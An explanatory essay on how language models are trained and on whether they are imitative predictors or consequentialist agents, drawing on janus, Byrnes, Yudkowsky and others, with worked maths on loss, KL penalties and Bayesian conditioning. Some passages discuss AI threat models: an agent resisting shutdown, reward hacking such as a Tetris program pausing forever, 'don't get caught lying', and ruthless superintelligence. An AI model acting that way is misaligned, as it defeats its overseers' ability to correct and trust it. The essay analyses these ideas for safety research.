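# Language models as imitative predictors: a third category beside planners and reinforced policies

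## How language models are trained, and three ways a system can come to act well

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT work by repeating this operation, as do the software agents that companies build from the same models. Researchers who write about the safety of AI agents have mostly thought about planners, which search for actions that reach a goal, and reinforced policies, whose habits come from reward. Some now argue that language models belong to a third category, the imitative predictor, because they get most of their competence from learning to predict what people write.

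### Predicting the next token

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and train the network on a very large body of them. This stage is pretraining. At each position the network has the tokens so far and spreads its probability over what could come next. Training then pushes down a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came, added up over the text:

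$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log_2 p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ is the network's adjustable weights. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. A token adds one bit to the loss if the network gave it probability 1/2, three bits if it gave it 1/8, and nothing if it gave it 1.

Over enough text, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often writers write each continuation. If one in five people who work out 347 × 28 gets it wrong, the best possible predictor puts about 80% on 9,716 and spreads the other 20% over common wrong answers, because the loss measures how well it predicts what people write, whether or not it is correct.

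Predicting text is a demanding task. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a worked long multiplication requires knowing the method, and continuing the record of a chess game requires knowing the rules of chess. This is why developers begin by making a text predictor even when they have no use for one as such.

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The output is an action when software executes it as a command, rather than an answer for a person to read. *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a travel agent that works this way. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a flight search, then a program runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues predicting. This loop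 does not require computing an action's consequences, although predicting a careful person's next move well may well depend on doing so.

### What a base model does with a prompt

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it continues any text it is given, even a question or a request. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, since quiz questions tend to come in lists. He also gave the large base model Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

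A user can get better behavior out of a base model without changing it at all, by conditioning. To condition a probability distribution is to throw away every case that conflicts with some new fact and rescale the rest so that they add up to one:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose 100 documents contain the question about France. Eighty are quizzes, in which another question follows, and 20 are conversations, in which an answer follows, so the chance of an answer is 20%. If the label "Assistant:" is then added after the question, only documents with such a label at that point still match. If those are 15 of the conversations and one of the quizzes, the chance of an answer rises to 15 in 16, or about 94%. Marks and colleagues describe an early assistant that worked on this principle, with fourteen sample conversations pasted in before the user's request. They stress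 that a model with such a prompt is still a predictor; the prompt has only made helpful continuations the most probable.

### Post-training

Developers rarely rely on prompting alone. Training after pretraining is called post-training, and the standard sequence has three stages.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. As Lambert notes, the loss is the same as above, except that developers usually compute it only on the answer, not the user's question. The model is still learning to imitate, but from a narrower and better-chosen set of demonstrators. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose approach later developers followed, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million, mostly written by other AI models.

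The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The language model then writes complete answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely, so the language model is now learning from its own attempts. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people preferred InstructGPT models to much larger base models working from a prompt. The reward measures a reader's opinion of an answer, which includes a forecast of the answer's consequences but is not based on observing them. The essay *Where do you get your capabilities from?* observes that if ChatGPT suggested something harmful, the raters did not try it out; they reasoned that it would be harmful.

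In the last stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's output by checking whether a math answer matches the expected one or code passes its tests. Flattery can't raise the score, but the program can still reward the wrong thing. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) reports a run in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while the model's real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

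RLVR was a small part of training at first. Tülu 3 used about 10,000 prompts for it. By Lambert's figures, DeepSeek R1, the 2025 model that made the method famous, took 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. That share has since grown a great deal. The stages also follow a less fixed order. After its first long round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek returned to training on example answers, using about 800,000 samples drawn largely from the model that round had produced. Several 2026 recipes use heavy reinforcement learning to train a set of specialists (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then train one final model to match them. Because that final model imitates reward-trained models, "learned by imitation" is a less clear-cut label than it was in 2022.

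### Measuring how far training has moved a model

Reward can push a model a long way from where it started, including into text that scores well and reads badly. RLHF therefore usually includes a KL penalty, a charge for departing from a reference model, which is normally the model as it stood before reward training. The charge is in units of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $P$ departs from another, $Q$:

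$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Take a model that answers some question bluntly half the time and warmly half the time, and suppose that after reward training it answers warmly nine times in ten. The move from 50/50 to 90/10 costs

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.763 - 0.232 = 0.531 \text{ bits.}$$

On average, a single answer from the new model gives about half a bit of evidence that it came from that model and not the old one. The divergence depends on the direction of the change, and going from 90/10 back to 50/50 gives 0.74 bits. If $Q$ gives some outcome zero probability and $P$ gives it any, the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is infinite.

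On the same scale, conditioning on something that had probability $p$ moves the distribution by exactly $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. In the France example, 16 documents in 100 had the label, so conditioning on the label moved the distribution by about 2.6 bits. A prompt that picks out one document in a thousand moves it by about ten bits.

### One task, three ways to do it well

Researchers have tested all three kinds of system, or close approximations of them, on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an AI system looks up flights, hotels and restaurants in a database of nearly four million records and writes an itinerary. One request is for a seven-day trip to three Wisconsin cities, starting from Punta Gorda, Florida, for no more than $5,700. An itinerary succeeds only if it meets every stated requirement and every common-sense one, such as not scheduling two journeys at the same time.

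A **planner** chooses actions by searching over their predicted consequences for those that best meet a goal. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) describes a nearly pure case. A language model turns the request into formal constraints, and a solver called Z3 searches combinations of flights and hotels for up to half an hour until it finds one that satisfies them all. Zhu and colleagues report a 93.9% success rate for this method. The solver keeps the plan under budget by adding up the prices and rejecting combinations that cost too much, so it needs no example of a good itinerary. If the budget is cut to $4,000, the same search finds a cheaper trip or reports that none exists.

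A **reinforced policy** is a system whose tendencies to act were strengthened or weakened by reward. (A policy, in this field, is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation.) It need not search when it acts. Zhu and colleagues had their model attempt each request eight times and compared every attempt's reward $r_i$ with its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

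If two of the eight itineraries succeed and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the successes get a weight of about +1.7 and the failures about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the successful itineraries more likely and the tokens in the failed ones less likely. Over many requests, this strengthens habits that tend to lead to success, such as totaling the costs before answering. The best model reached 56.9%.

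Training strengthens whatever habit earned the reward, which may have little to do with travel. In early experiments for *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the scoring rules gave a lot of credit for meeting easy constraints, and the model ended up giving the same response to every request.

An **imitative predictor** acts by producing what it predicts a demonstrator, such as a human writer, would produce. It would handle the Wisconsin trip well if its training text held many itineraries by competent travel agents and the context made that kind of author likely. Its plan would then fit the budget because those travel agents' plans do. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for learning from an expert's actions $a_i$ in situations $s_i$ as $-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$, which is the next-token loss with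 actions in place of tokens. The paper also describes the standard weakness of imitation. An agent that has only seen successful flight bookings has never seen the error message that follows a wrong date, and one small mistake can take it into situations that no demonstration covers, where it makes more mistakes. On TravelPlanner, imitation alone raised the scores of the paper's three small models from 0% to between 17% and 19%.

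*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained one 7-billion-parameter model first by imitation and then by reward. The model solved 0.1% of the test requests at the start, 19.7% after imitating 1,198 successful runs, and 62.8% after reward training. These scores don't establish how well imitation works in general, because the researchers kept the imitation stage small on purpose, the demonstrator was another AI model, and the starting model had already been through general post-training. The scores don't rank the three categories either, since *TriFlow* (2025), which takes GPT-4o through fixed phases of retrieval, planning and governance, passed 91.1% of the same benchmark's 180 validation requests.

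The reward stage depends heavily on what comes before it. If all eight attempts fail, all eight rewards are equal, and there is nothing to strengthen. Zhu and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model that never succeeded, and when they rewarded only complete success, all five of their runs collapsed. Wu and colleagues used the same all-or-nothing reward on their 7-billion-parameter model after its imitation stage and got 60.9%. The models and setups differ, so the comparison is loose, but Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on three other tasks, where reward training without an imitation stage was unstable and gave the worst results. Reward can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally, and in a language model those first attempts come from imitation.

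### Competence with no human demonstrations

A system can learn to act well without human examples. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave their program AlphaZero the rules of chess, shogi and Go, but no human games. Its network started with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. A tree search uses both to simulate continuations and produce better move probabilities. AlphaZero plays a full game against itself this way, then adjusts the network to bring its estimate closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those from the search.

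In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of their 100 games. During training it discovered all twelve of the most popular human openings on its own and played them often. So behavior that looks human is weak evidence of imitation, because people and machines sometimes find the same good move independently.

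AlphaZero is both a planner and a reinforced policy. Part of its loss has the same form as the next-token loss, but the network is trained to predict the search's move probabilities. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine which category a system belongs to, because the category also depends on where the training targets came from. AlphaZero's targets came from search and from the results of games.

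Go allows a direct comparison between learning from people and learning from self-play. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned partly from 30 million positions in expert games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts how AlphaGo Zero showed a year later that none of that data was necessary. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) reports that DeepMind also trained a network on human games alone. That network improved faster at first, but the self-play network ended up about 500 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the stronger side can expect to score about 95% of the points. Yet at every stage of training, the self-play network was worse at predicting what a human expert would play, because it predicted the better move when the expert had played a weaker one.

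Safety writers call planners and reinforced policies consequentialist, in a sense distinct from the ethical theory, because search or reward selects their actions for their effects. Training selects a pure imitator's actions for their likeness to a demonstrator's, and any concern with effects is the demonstrator's own. A modern language model is trained by both imitation and reinforcement, which raises two questions. Does its competence come from the people whose text it learned to predict, or from the rewards that came afterwards? And to the extent that it is a predictor, does it avoid the dangers people expect from consequentialist systems, or does prediction carry risks of its own?

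## The argument that imitation is a separate source of competence

The case for putting text predictors in a separate category goes back to *Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 by the pseudonymous researcher janus. Safety writers then sorted future AI systems into a few types, mostly taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An agent acts to achieve a goal, an oracle gives true answers to questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a tool does the one job it was built for. janus asked which of these GPT was. The essay uses "GPT" for any network of the same general design that learns by predicting the next token, and its main example is GPT-3, a base model.

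### Why a base model fits none of the older types

With the right prompt, GPT-3 could pass for any of the four. janus therefore rejected all the labels, because they describe behavior that some prompts bring out rather than what the model was trained to do.

The oracle label fits a base model poorly because an oracle should give true answers, whereas pretraining favors whatever people tend to write, including mistakes. janus relays a story about a user who told the model to simulate a supersmart version of itself, and the first thing it then wrote was the correct answer. The genie and tool labels have similar problems, since a base model that reads a command may write more commands instead of carrying it out, and nobody had optimized GPT-3 for the particular jobs people gave it.

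The agent label is harder to reject, because one can always describe GPT as an agent whose only goal is to predict text well. janus argues that such an agent would steer conversations toward text that is easy to predict, improve itself if it could, and resist shutdown, because it couldn't predict text while switched off. Pretraining doesn't reward these behaviors. It scores each prediction only on its own accuracy, and the next token always comes from the document, whatever the network predicted before, so the network can't lower its loss by influencing later text.

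Behavior cloning, the established name for training a system to copy a demonstrator, comes closer, but janus found it too narrow because it suggests a single demonstrator whose skill limits the system's. GPT's training text comes from a huge number of people, and most prompts describe situations that appear nowhere in it, so the network has to learn general regularities in how text continues. As a counterexample to the limit, janus cites the Decision Transformer, a sequence predictor that learned from random attempts at a task and could then produce much better ones.

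janus's own word for the network is *simulator*, and the people, agents and processes whose text it generates are *simulacra*. The analogy is with physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the material, even though those laws governed every movement of the pen. In the same way, a character in generated text may have a goal or hold a false belief, and a minute later the same network can generate another character with the opposite goal. janus calls one consequence the prediction orthogonality thesis: a predictor can simulate agents with any objective, at any level of skill up to its own.

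The distinction does not guarantee safety. The same weights can write as a careful doctor or as a poisoner, and a simulated poisoner with access to real tools could do harm. The distinction also doesn't explain how a model that simulates good chess players produces good play.

### Where the skill comes from

In 2023 another pseudonymous writer, tailcalled, took up that problem in *Where do you get your capabilities from?* The same subtasks keep coming up in the world, tailcalled argues, and a capable system contains solutions to them that some process put there. In ordinary programming, a programmer works out the solutions and writes them down. Consequentialism finds them by considering or trying various options and keeping what works; tailcalled includes evolution, markets and reinforcement learning in this category. Imitation is a shortcut, because people have already found out what works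 and a system that copies them gets the skill without repeating the search. On this view, all capability originates in consequentialism, and an imitator's capability originates in the consequentialism of those it copies.

This matters because of the orthogonality thesis, a standard premise of arguments about AI risk, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The thesis applies to planners. The solver that finds an affordable trip to Wisconsin would find the most expensive one just as well after a small change to its constraints. tailcalled thinks the thesis partly fails for imitation, because the actions an imitator copies were already useful for things people want. Most advice on treating burns, for example, comes from writers who want burns to heal. janus's apparently opposite thesis is about what a predictor could simulate with the right prompt, whereas tailcalled's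 claim is about what it will tend to pick up from the text people have written.

Steven Byrnes works on the safety of a hypothetical future AI that would learn the way brains do. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he argues that if an AI's output is part of a skillful plan to do something impressive, something must explain why the AI produced that output, since random outputs would almost never succeed. His later essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) uses the example of an AI that founds an innovative company and runs it for years. Byrnes claims that only two explanations work in practice. Either the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfill them, or it has learned to predict what a skilled human would do and takes that action itself.

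Byrnes thinks the second explanation covers nearly everything that today's language models do well, and he stresses how strange the mechanism is. When the next letter in a training text is "a", pretraining makes the network more likely to output "a" in that context, which turns an observation directly into a behavior. Brains don't work like this. Someone listening to a friend predicts sounds, but speaking takes motor commands to the larynx, and there is no simple way to translate one into the other. People do imitate each other, but according to Byrnes they do it because they want to, and the wanting ultimately comes from the brain's own reward signals. This makes people selective about imitation in a way that a base model is not. Someone may well try skateboarding after seeing an admired friend take it up, but becomes less likely to try it after seeing a despised acquaintance do so.

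He uses this to explain why people are broadly right to take a language model's niceness at face value, or at least were before RLVR became important. In ordinary text, kind behavior is rarely the start of a ruthless scheme, so a model that continues text as people would rarely writes one. A system that learned only from reward would not pick up this pattern from people. It could learn exactly what they want without coming to care about it.

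### How much of the competence is imitation?

Byrnes puts the share at 99% and attributes the other 1% to post-training. He explains the figure with a "somewhat-made-up" example in which a prompt asks for a difficult mathematical proof. The first two columns below give his guesses at the chance of a correct answer after each stage. The third converts each improvement into bits, the number of times the chance of success has doubled, calculated as $\log_2(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})$.

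| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialization | $10^{-50}$ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| Preference training (RLHF or similar) | 1% | 3.3 |
| RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits. That is 95%, so the example falls a little short of the claim it illustrates.

The shortfall hardly matters, because the percentage depends mostly on the initial probability estimate. An untrained network spreads its probability roughly evenly over its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, $10^{-50}$ is the chance of producing one particular text ten tokens long. A real proof might take 300 tokens, which gives $10^{-1500}$. Even if $10^{300}$ different wordings would do, pretraining's share rises to 99.8%. But most of those extra bits go toward writing grammatical English and well-formed notation. Because the baseline is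 random noise, a model that had learned only that much, and no mathematics, would gain most of them too.

It also leaves out usefulness. At 0.1%, a user needs about a thousand attempts per correct proof, and some way to recognize it. At 30%, three or four attempts are enough. In the discussion of a further post by Byrnes, *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), one commenter observed that going from $10^{-100}$ to 0.1% may change nothing in practice, while going from 0.1% to 90% solves the task. The effect is larger on long tasks. Byrnes imagines a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row, with a base model that gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing is $10^{-20}$. If RLVR raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the chance of finishing rises to about 36%. Byrnes would not call that a new path to the solution, since the base model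 already took every step some of the time, but it makes the problem solvable in practice.

Another reader asked why companies would use a fifth or more of their training compute on reinforcement learning if it contributes so little. Byrnes responded by rewording one of his headings. He had written that an hour of reinforcement learning on a processor contributes far less to a model's capabilities than an hour of imitation; he now writes that it conveys far less information. He says RLVR changes the model only slightly but makes it much better at what companies care about. According to him, companies get the same change through imitation, which is cheaper, whenever another model already has the skill to copy. But imitation can't advance the frontier, so some company still has to pay for reinforcement learning.

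The remaining claim is about information, which is easier to defend than one about competence but implies less about safety. A commenter pointed out that pretraining teaches a model which pastry a particular bakery is known for, along with an enormous number of similar facts, and that these take up a lot of bits. A general disposition, such as ruthlessness in pursuing a score, might take very few. Byrnes replied that pretraining shapes goals as well as knowledge. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a line about putting on a coat. If the model is connected to tools, the same expectation becomes a goal-directed action, and the goal still comes from how people behave. This is a fair answer to the idea that pretraining supplies only facts, but it doesn't establish any limit on how far a few bits of reward could change those goals.

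The better argument for giving pretraining priority, which doesn't depend on bits, is that reinforcement learning needs some early successes to reward, as the collapsed TravelPlanner runs showed. In Byrnes's example, a pretrained model sometimes succeeds, but an untrained one never will. Byrnes also argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that post-training changes the weights much less than pretraining does, partly because RLVR spends most of its compute generating attempts, and he cites several RLVR experiments as evidence. He adds that all this might stop being true if RLVR grows enough, and that people should then be more concerned about deception.

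### Does the category describe the system or only its history?

One objection is that the term "imitative predictor" classifies systems by how they were produced, while safety depends on what they do now. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a version of this objection in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He points out that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. Likewise, training a network to predict text may produce one that works by quite different means. His example is research at Anthropic on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which found a mechanism that the phrase "next-token prediction" doesn't suggest. The model represents quantities such as the position in the line as helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves.

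Planning could be one of these internal methods. The best way to predict a strong chess player's next move may be to search for good moves, in which case the imitative predictor has a planner inside it. Learning by prediction therefore doesn't rule out planning. Byrnes's argument can still hold, because it is about why training favored one output over another. A network should search for the best move when predicting a grandmaster and for a plausible blunder when predicting a beginner, so the search is a means of predicting. That holds on the kind of text the network learned from, but the training history alone doesn't show whether it holds in unfamiliar situations.

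Alexander also argues that people are predictors, citing predictive coding, a leading theory in which the brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input. But even if people and language models learn in similar ways, Byrnes's distinction between hearing and speaking helps show that they turn what they learn into behavior differently. A person who predicts that a tiger will pounce doesn't pounce as a result, while a language model's prediction is its output.

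Protein models raise a different difficulty. A network can learn from protein sequences the way GPT learns from text, and it becomes good at predicting proteins even though the data contains no skilled agent to copy. tailcalled answered that the skill comes from evolution, which is itself a consequentialist process. This preserves the claim that all capability begins with consequentialism, but it weakens the safety argument, because if evolution counts as a demonstrator, learning from a demonstrator is no reason to expect humane values.

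The example also applies to ordinary language models more than it might seem. tailcalled's essay has a separate heading for unsupervised prediction of the world, which builds a map of how things behave without imitating anyone. Text contains plenty of material for such a map, including weather records, experimental results and computer-generated tables. A model's knowledge of chemistry comes partly from how chemists write and partly from how chemicals behave, and only the first part carries human habits with it. Byrnes accepts that much of the training data is fiction or raw data dumps, and that models sometimes generalize in ways no person would. He mentions jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and death threats from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

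### Predicting people may be harder than being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, rejects the word "imitator". *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that predicting what someone will write can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a list on the internet that gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. To predict the primes, a model must factor the product, whereas whoever wrote the list could start with the primes and multiply them.

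If the writer picks two-digit primes, such as 83 and 89, multiplying them is easy. The text gives the product, 7,387, first, and the network has to predict the factors. There are 21 two-digit primes, so a network that can't factor and gives each one equal probability has a loss of about 4.4 bits on the first factor. A network that can factor has a loss of one bit, because either prime could come first. Training therefore pushes toward factoring, although the writer never had to factor anything. With very large primes, the list is still easy to write. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any GPT to predict it, but one that could would still have a lower loss.

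Predicting even ordinary text can take more ability than writing it. The results section of a scientific paper reports an experiment's outcome, which the scientists may not have been able to foresee. An author may have spent days on an essay, but the network has to predict each word in one quick pass. It also has to predict which mistakes people make. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who works out what an error-prone character would get wrong but need not be error-prone herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.

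A commenter on the post called the comparison between "the GPT task" and "being a human" a type error. Brains also predict their sensory input, and predicting the signals from a human retina perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Which task is harder therefore depends on the level of performance required in each. Yudkowsky replied that he had been answering a narrower claim, that AIs trained on human text can't get smarter than the people who wrote it. The primes example is enough to refute that claim. It doesn't show how far any real network will get, because the lowest possible loss is a property of the task and is weak evidence of what a network of a given size will learn.

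Byrnes separately objects that he thinks Yudkowsky has in mind the human kind of prediction, in which a person expects something and then decides what to do about it. The actress, for example, has a life offstage and her own reasons for playing the part. In a pretrained model, the prediction is itself the action, and there is no further step at which a hidden agent decides whether to go along with it. This weakens the actress as a picture of hidden motives, but it doesn't address the point about primes or the possibility that the network produces human-looking text by thoroughly inhuman means.

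The primes also show how imitation can exceed its sources. A user who types in a product may get back factors that no author of such a list could have worked out, even though the finished line looks just like one a person would write. Human text often gives the result of a process before the ingredients, so a good enough predictor has to work backwards. Whether imitation is "limited to human ability" therefore depends on what that phrase means. tailcalled expects an imitator to match the best humans in every field at once, which no single person can do, but not to go far beyond them.

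### Could an imitator become superintelligent?

Byrnes agrees with tailcalled about the ceiling, and the 2026 essay draws a pessimistic conclusion from it. If language models keep getting their powers mainly from imitation, he argues, they will never get far past the human data, and someone will eventually reach superintelligence by another method that uses consequentialism. If someone does take language models far past the human data, they can do so only by giving the models the full powers of consequentialism. He expects a ruthless system in both cases, unless researchers first invent a way to prevent it.

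Byrnes calls such a system ruthless because it looks for whatever maximizes its objective, by any means available. For example, a program that learned to play Tetris paused the game forever to avoid losing. An objective like "it's good if the human is happy" might lead a more capable system to drug the human, and "it's bad to lie" might turn into "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes doesn't think consequentialism has to be like this, since people are consequentialists to a considerable degree and mostly not ruthless. But he attributes that to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system, and nobody yet knows how to write such instincts into a machine's reward system.

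Several readers asked why there are only two sources of competence. Byrnes granted that conventional programming is another, doubted that it leads to superintelligence, and said that if a further approach looked promising, lots of people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is a reasonable bet about the field, but much weaker than a proof that there are only two sources. One commenter pointed out that people constantly revise their beliefs after small surprises, which is neither copying anyone nor pursuing a goal in any alarming sense.

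Byrnes argues from history that imitation has a ceiling. Humans had much the same brains in the Pleistocene as they have now, and they invented science and industry without training data about either. He proposes sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world inside, leaving them for the equivalent of thousands of years, and seeing whether they make comparable progress. He thinks language models as we know them could not.

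Victor Levoso, commenting on the essay, replied that this would be a failure to imitate. Humans invented writing, so a perfect imitator of humans would invent it too in a world without it. If language models in the box made no progress, that would show that they copy people badly, but it would leave open what a better copy could do. Such a copy would still be a consequentialist, as people are, but it might have picked up their social instincts along with their inventiveness. Levoso suspects that developers would in practice end up with something ruthless by accident, but he argues that Byrnes hasn't ruled out this alternative.

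*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that language models are good at imitating a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, but bad at imitating the change from one to the other. Its reason is that a person's brain keeps changing as he studies, while a model's weights stay fixed once training ends. To imitate his learning, the model would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary activations while it reads.

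He illustrates this with an experiment that he says nobody has done. A model would be trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt and asked tricky questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that it would fail, because nobody can make sense of eigenvectors without first understanding matrices, and the network has only a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another before it must produce a token. It starts the next token with the same weights, which reading the textbooks hasn't changed, so it still can't understand them.

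One reply was that the model can write notes. Each token it produces goes back in at the first layer, so a line of reasoning can run for as many steps as it needs, and the model could learn to write explanations that its early layers take in quickly. Byrnes answered that notes just give the model more textbook to read. He grants that a model with a long enough scratchpad can carry out any computation in principle, but doubts that this would work in practice. The reply is also weak as a defense of imitation, because it relies on reinforcement learning to teach the model to take such notes. It is stronger as support for a more modest claim, that automating AI research may not require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. Language models' recent proofs of open problems are also relevant, though Byrnes regards the main one he has in mind as a small addition to concepts that people had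 already built.

If notes aren't enough and the weights have to keep changing, there must be a way to choose which new ideas to keep. Keeping whatever seems right to the model would let errors pile up over the centuries in the box. Byrnes concludes that the process needs an outside standard of success, that this standard amounts to an objective, and that the influence of human text fades as the model learns more from it.

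A commenter who put the chance of "nice AIs" above 50% accepted that the weights would have to change but disputed the rest. The commenter argued that developers could keep training the model's character alongside its new knowledge, and that the model could check new lessons against its existing values, much as people do. Byrnes remained skeptical that this would hold up under unlimited learning, but he named some results that would surprise him. He would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company skipped pretraining, used only RLVR from random weights, and got a system that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused by a decent model whose reasoning had become unreadable in any language after heavy RLVR. He might also be confused if reward training began to produce results that the base model had only a $10^{-100}$ chance of reaching, however cleverly anyone sampled from it.

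## Fine-tuning with a KL penalty as Bayesian conditioning

Byrnes treats reward training as a small change to a model that already imitates people. This idea has an exact mathematical form for one common kind of reward training, in which a developer rewards a language model for good completions and uses a KL penalty to discourage it from departing from its original probabilities. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best possible result of this training is the original model conditioned on evidence, much as a prompt conditions it. A model trained this way could therefore in principle still be a predictor, although actual training often breaks the assumptions behind the result.

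### The objective and its optimum

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the model gives completion $x$ before reward training, $r(x)$ the reward for that completion, and $\pi$ any candidate for the trained model. The objective is the average reward minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how heavily fine-tuning penalizes departing from the original model. The KL divergence uses natural logarithms, so it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

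Without the penalty, the model that maximizes reward would write the highest-scoring completion every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that a perfect reward wouldn't prevent it. Even if the reward identified the best possible story, nobody would want a model that could write only that story.

To find the best model with the penalty, define a new distribution by multiplying each original probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescaling:

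$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that this is the optimum. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta\,[\log \pi^*(x) - \log \pi_0(x) + \log Z]$. Substituting this into the objective makes the $\pi_0$ terms cancel, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

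The first term is the same for every candidate. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best model. A real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly, in which case maximizing the objective means minimizing this divergence over the models the network can represent.

Suppose a user asks why a program crashes, and the model has three possible answers. Answer A vaguely advises reinstalling something, B names the faulty line, and C names the line and supplies a fix.

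| Answer | Original probability | Reward | Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | Optimum at $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.01 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.84 |

At $\beta = 1$, the three products are $0.90$, $0.09e \approx 0.245$ and $0.01e^2 \approx 0.074$. Dividing them by their sum, 1.219, gives the fourth column. The average reward rises from 0.11 to 0.32, and the model moves only 0.18 bits from where it started. Always giving answer C would get a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 4.6, which is worse than leaving the model alone. At $\beta = 0.25$, the exponents are four times as large. The average reward rises to 1.81, and the model moves 5.3 bits.

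### Why this is a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possibility after some evidence $O$ comes in. One multiplies the prior probability of the possibility by its likelihood, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the possibility is true, and rescales:

$$P(x \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid x)\, P(x)}{P(O)}$$

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and $Z$ rescales their product, so the reward divided by $\beta$ is a log-likelihood. Since a likelihood can't exceed 1, Korbak and colleagues assume that rewards are never positive. This assumption doesn't restrict the result when rewards have an upper limit, because subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.

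In the example, subtracting 2 turns the rewards into −2, −1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the likelihoods are 0.135, 0.368 and 1. One can reach the optimum without training by drawing a thousand answers from the original model and keeping each one with a probability equal to its likelihood. This filter keeps about 122 of the 900 vague answers, 33 of the 90 that name the line, and all ten that include a fix. Those 165 answers have the proportions in the table. At $\beta = 0.25$, the same filter keeps only about 12 of the thousand answers, and ten of them include a fix.

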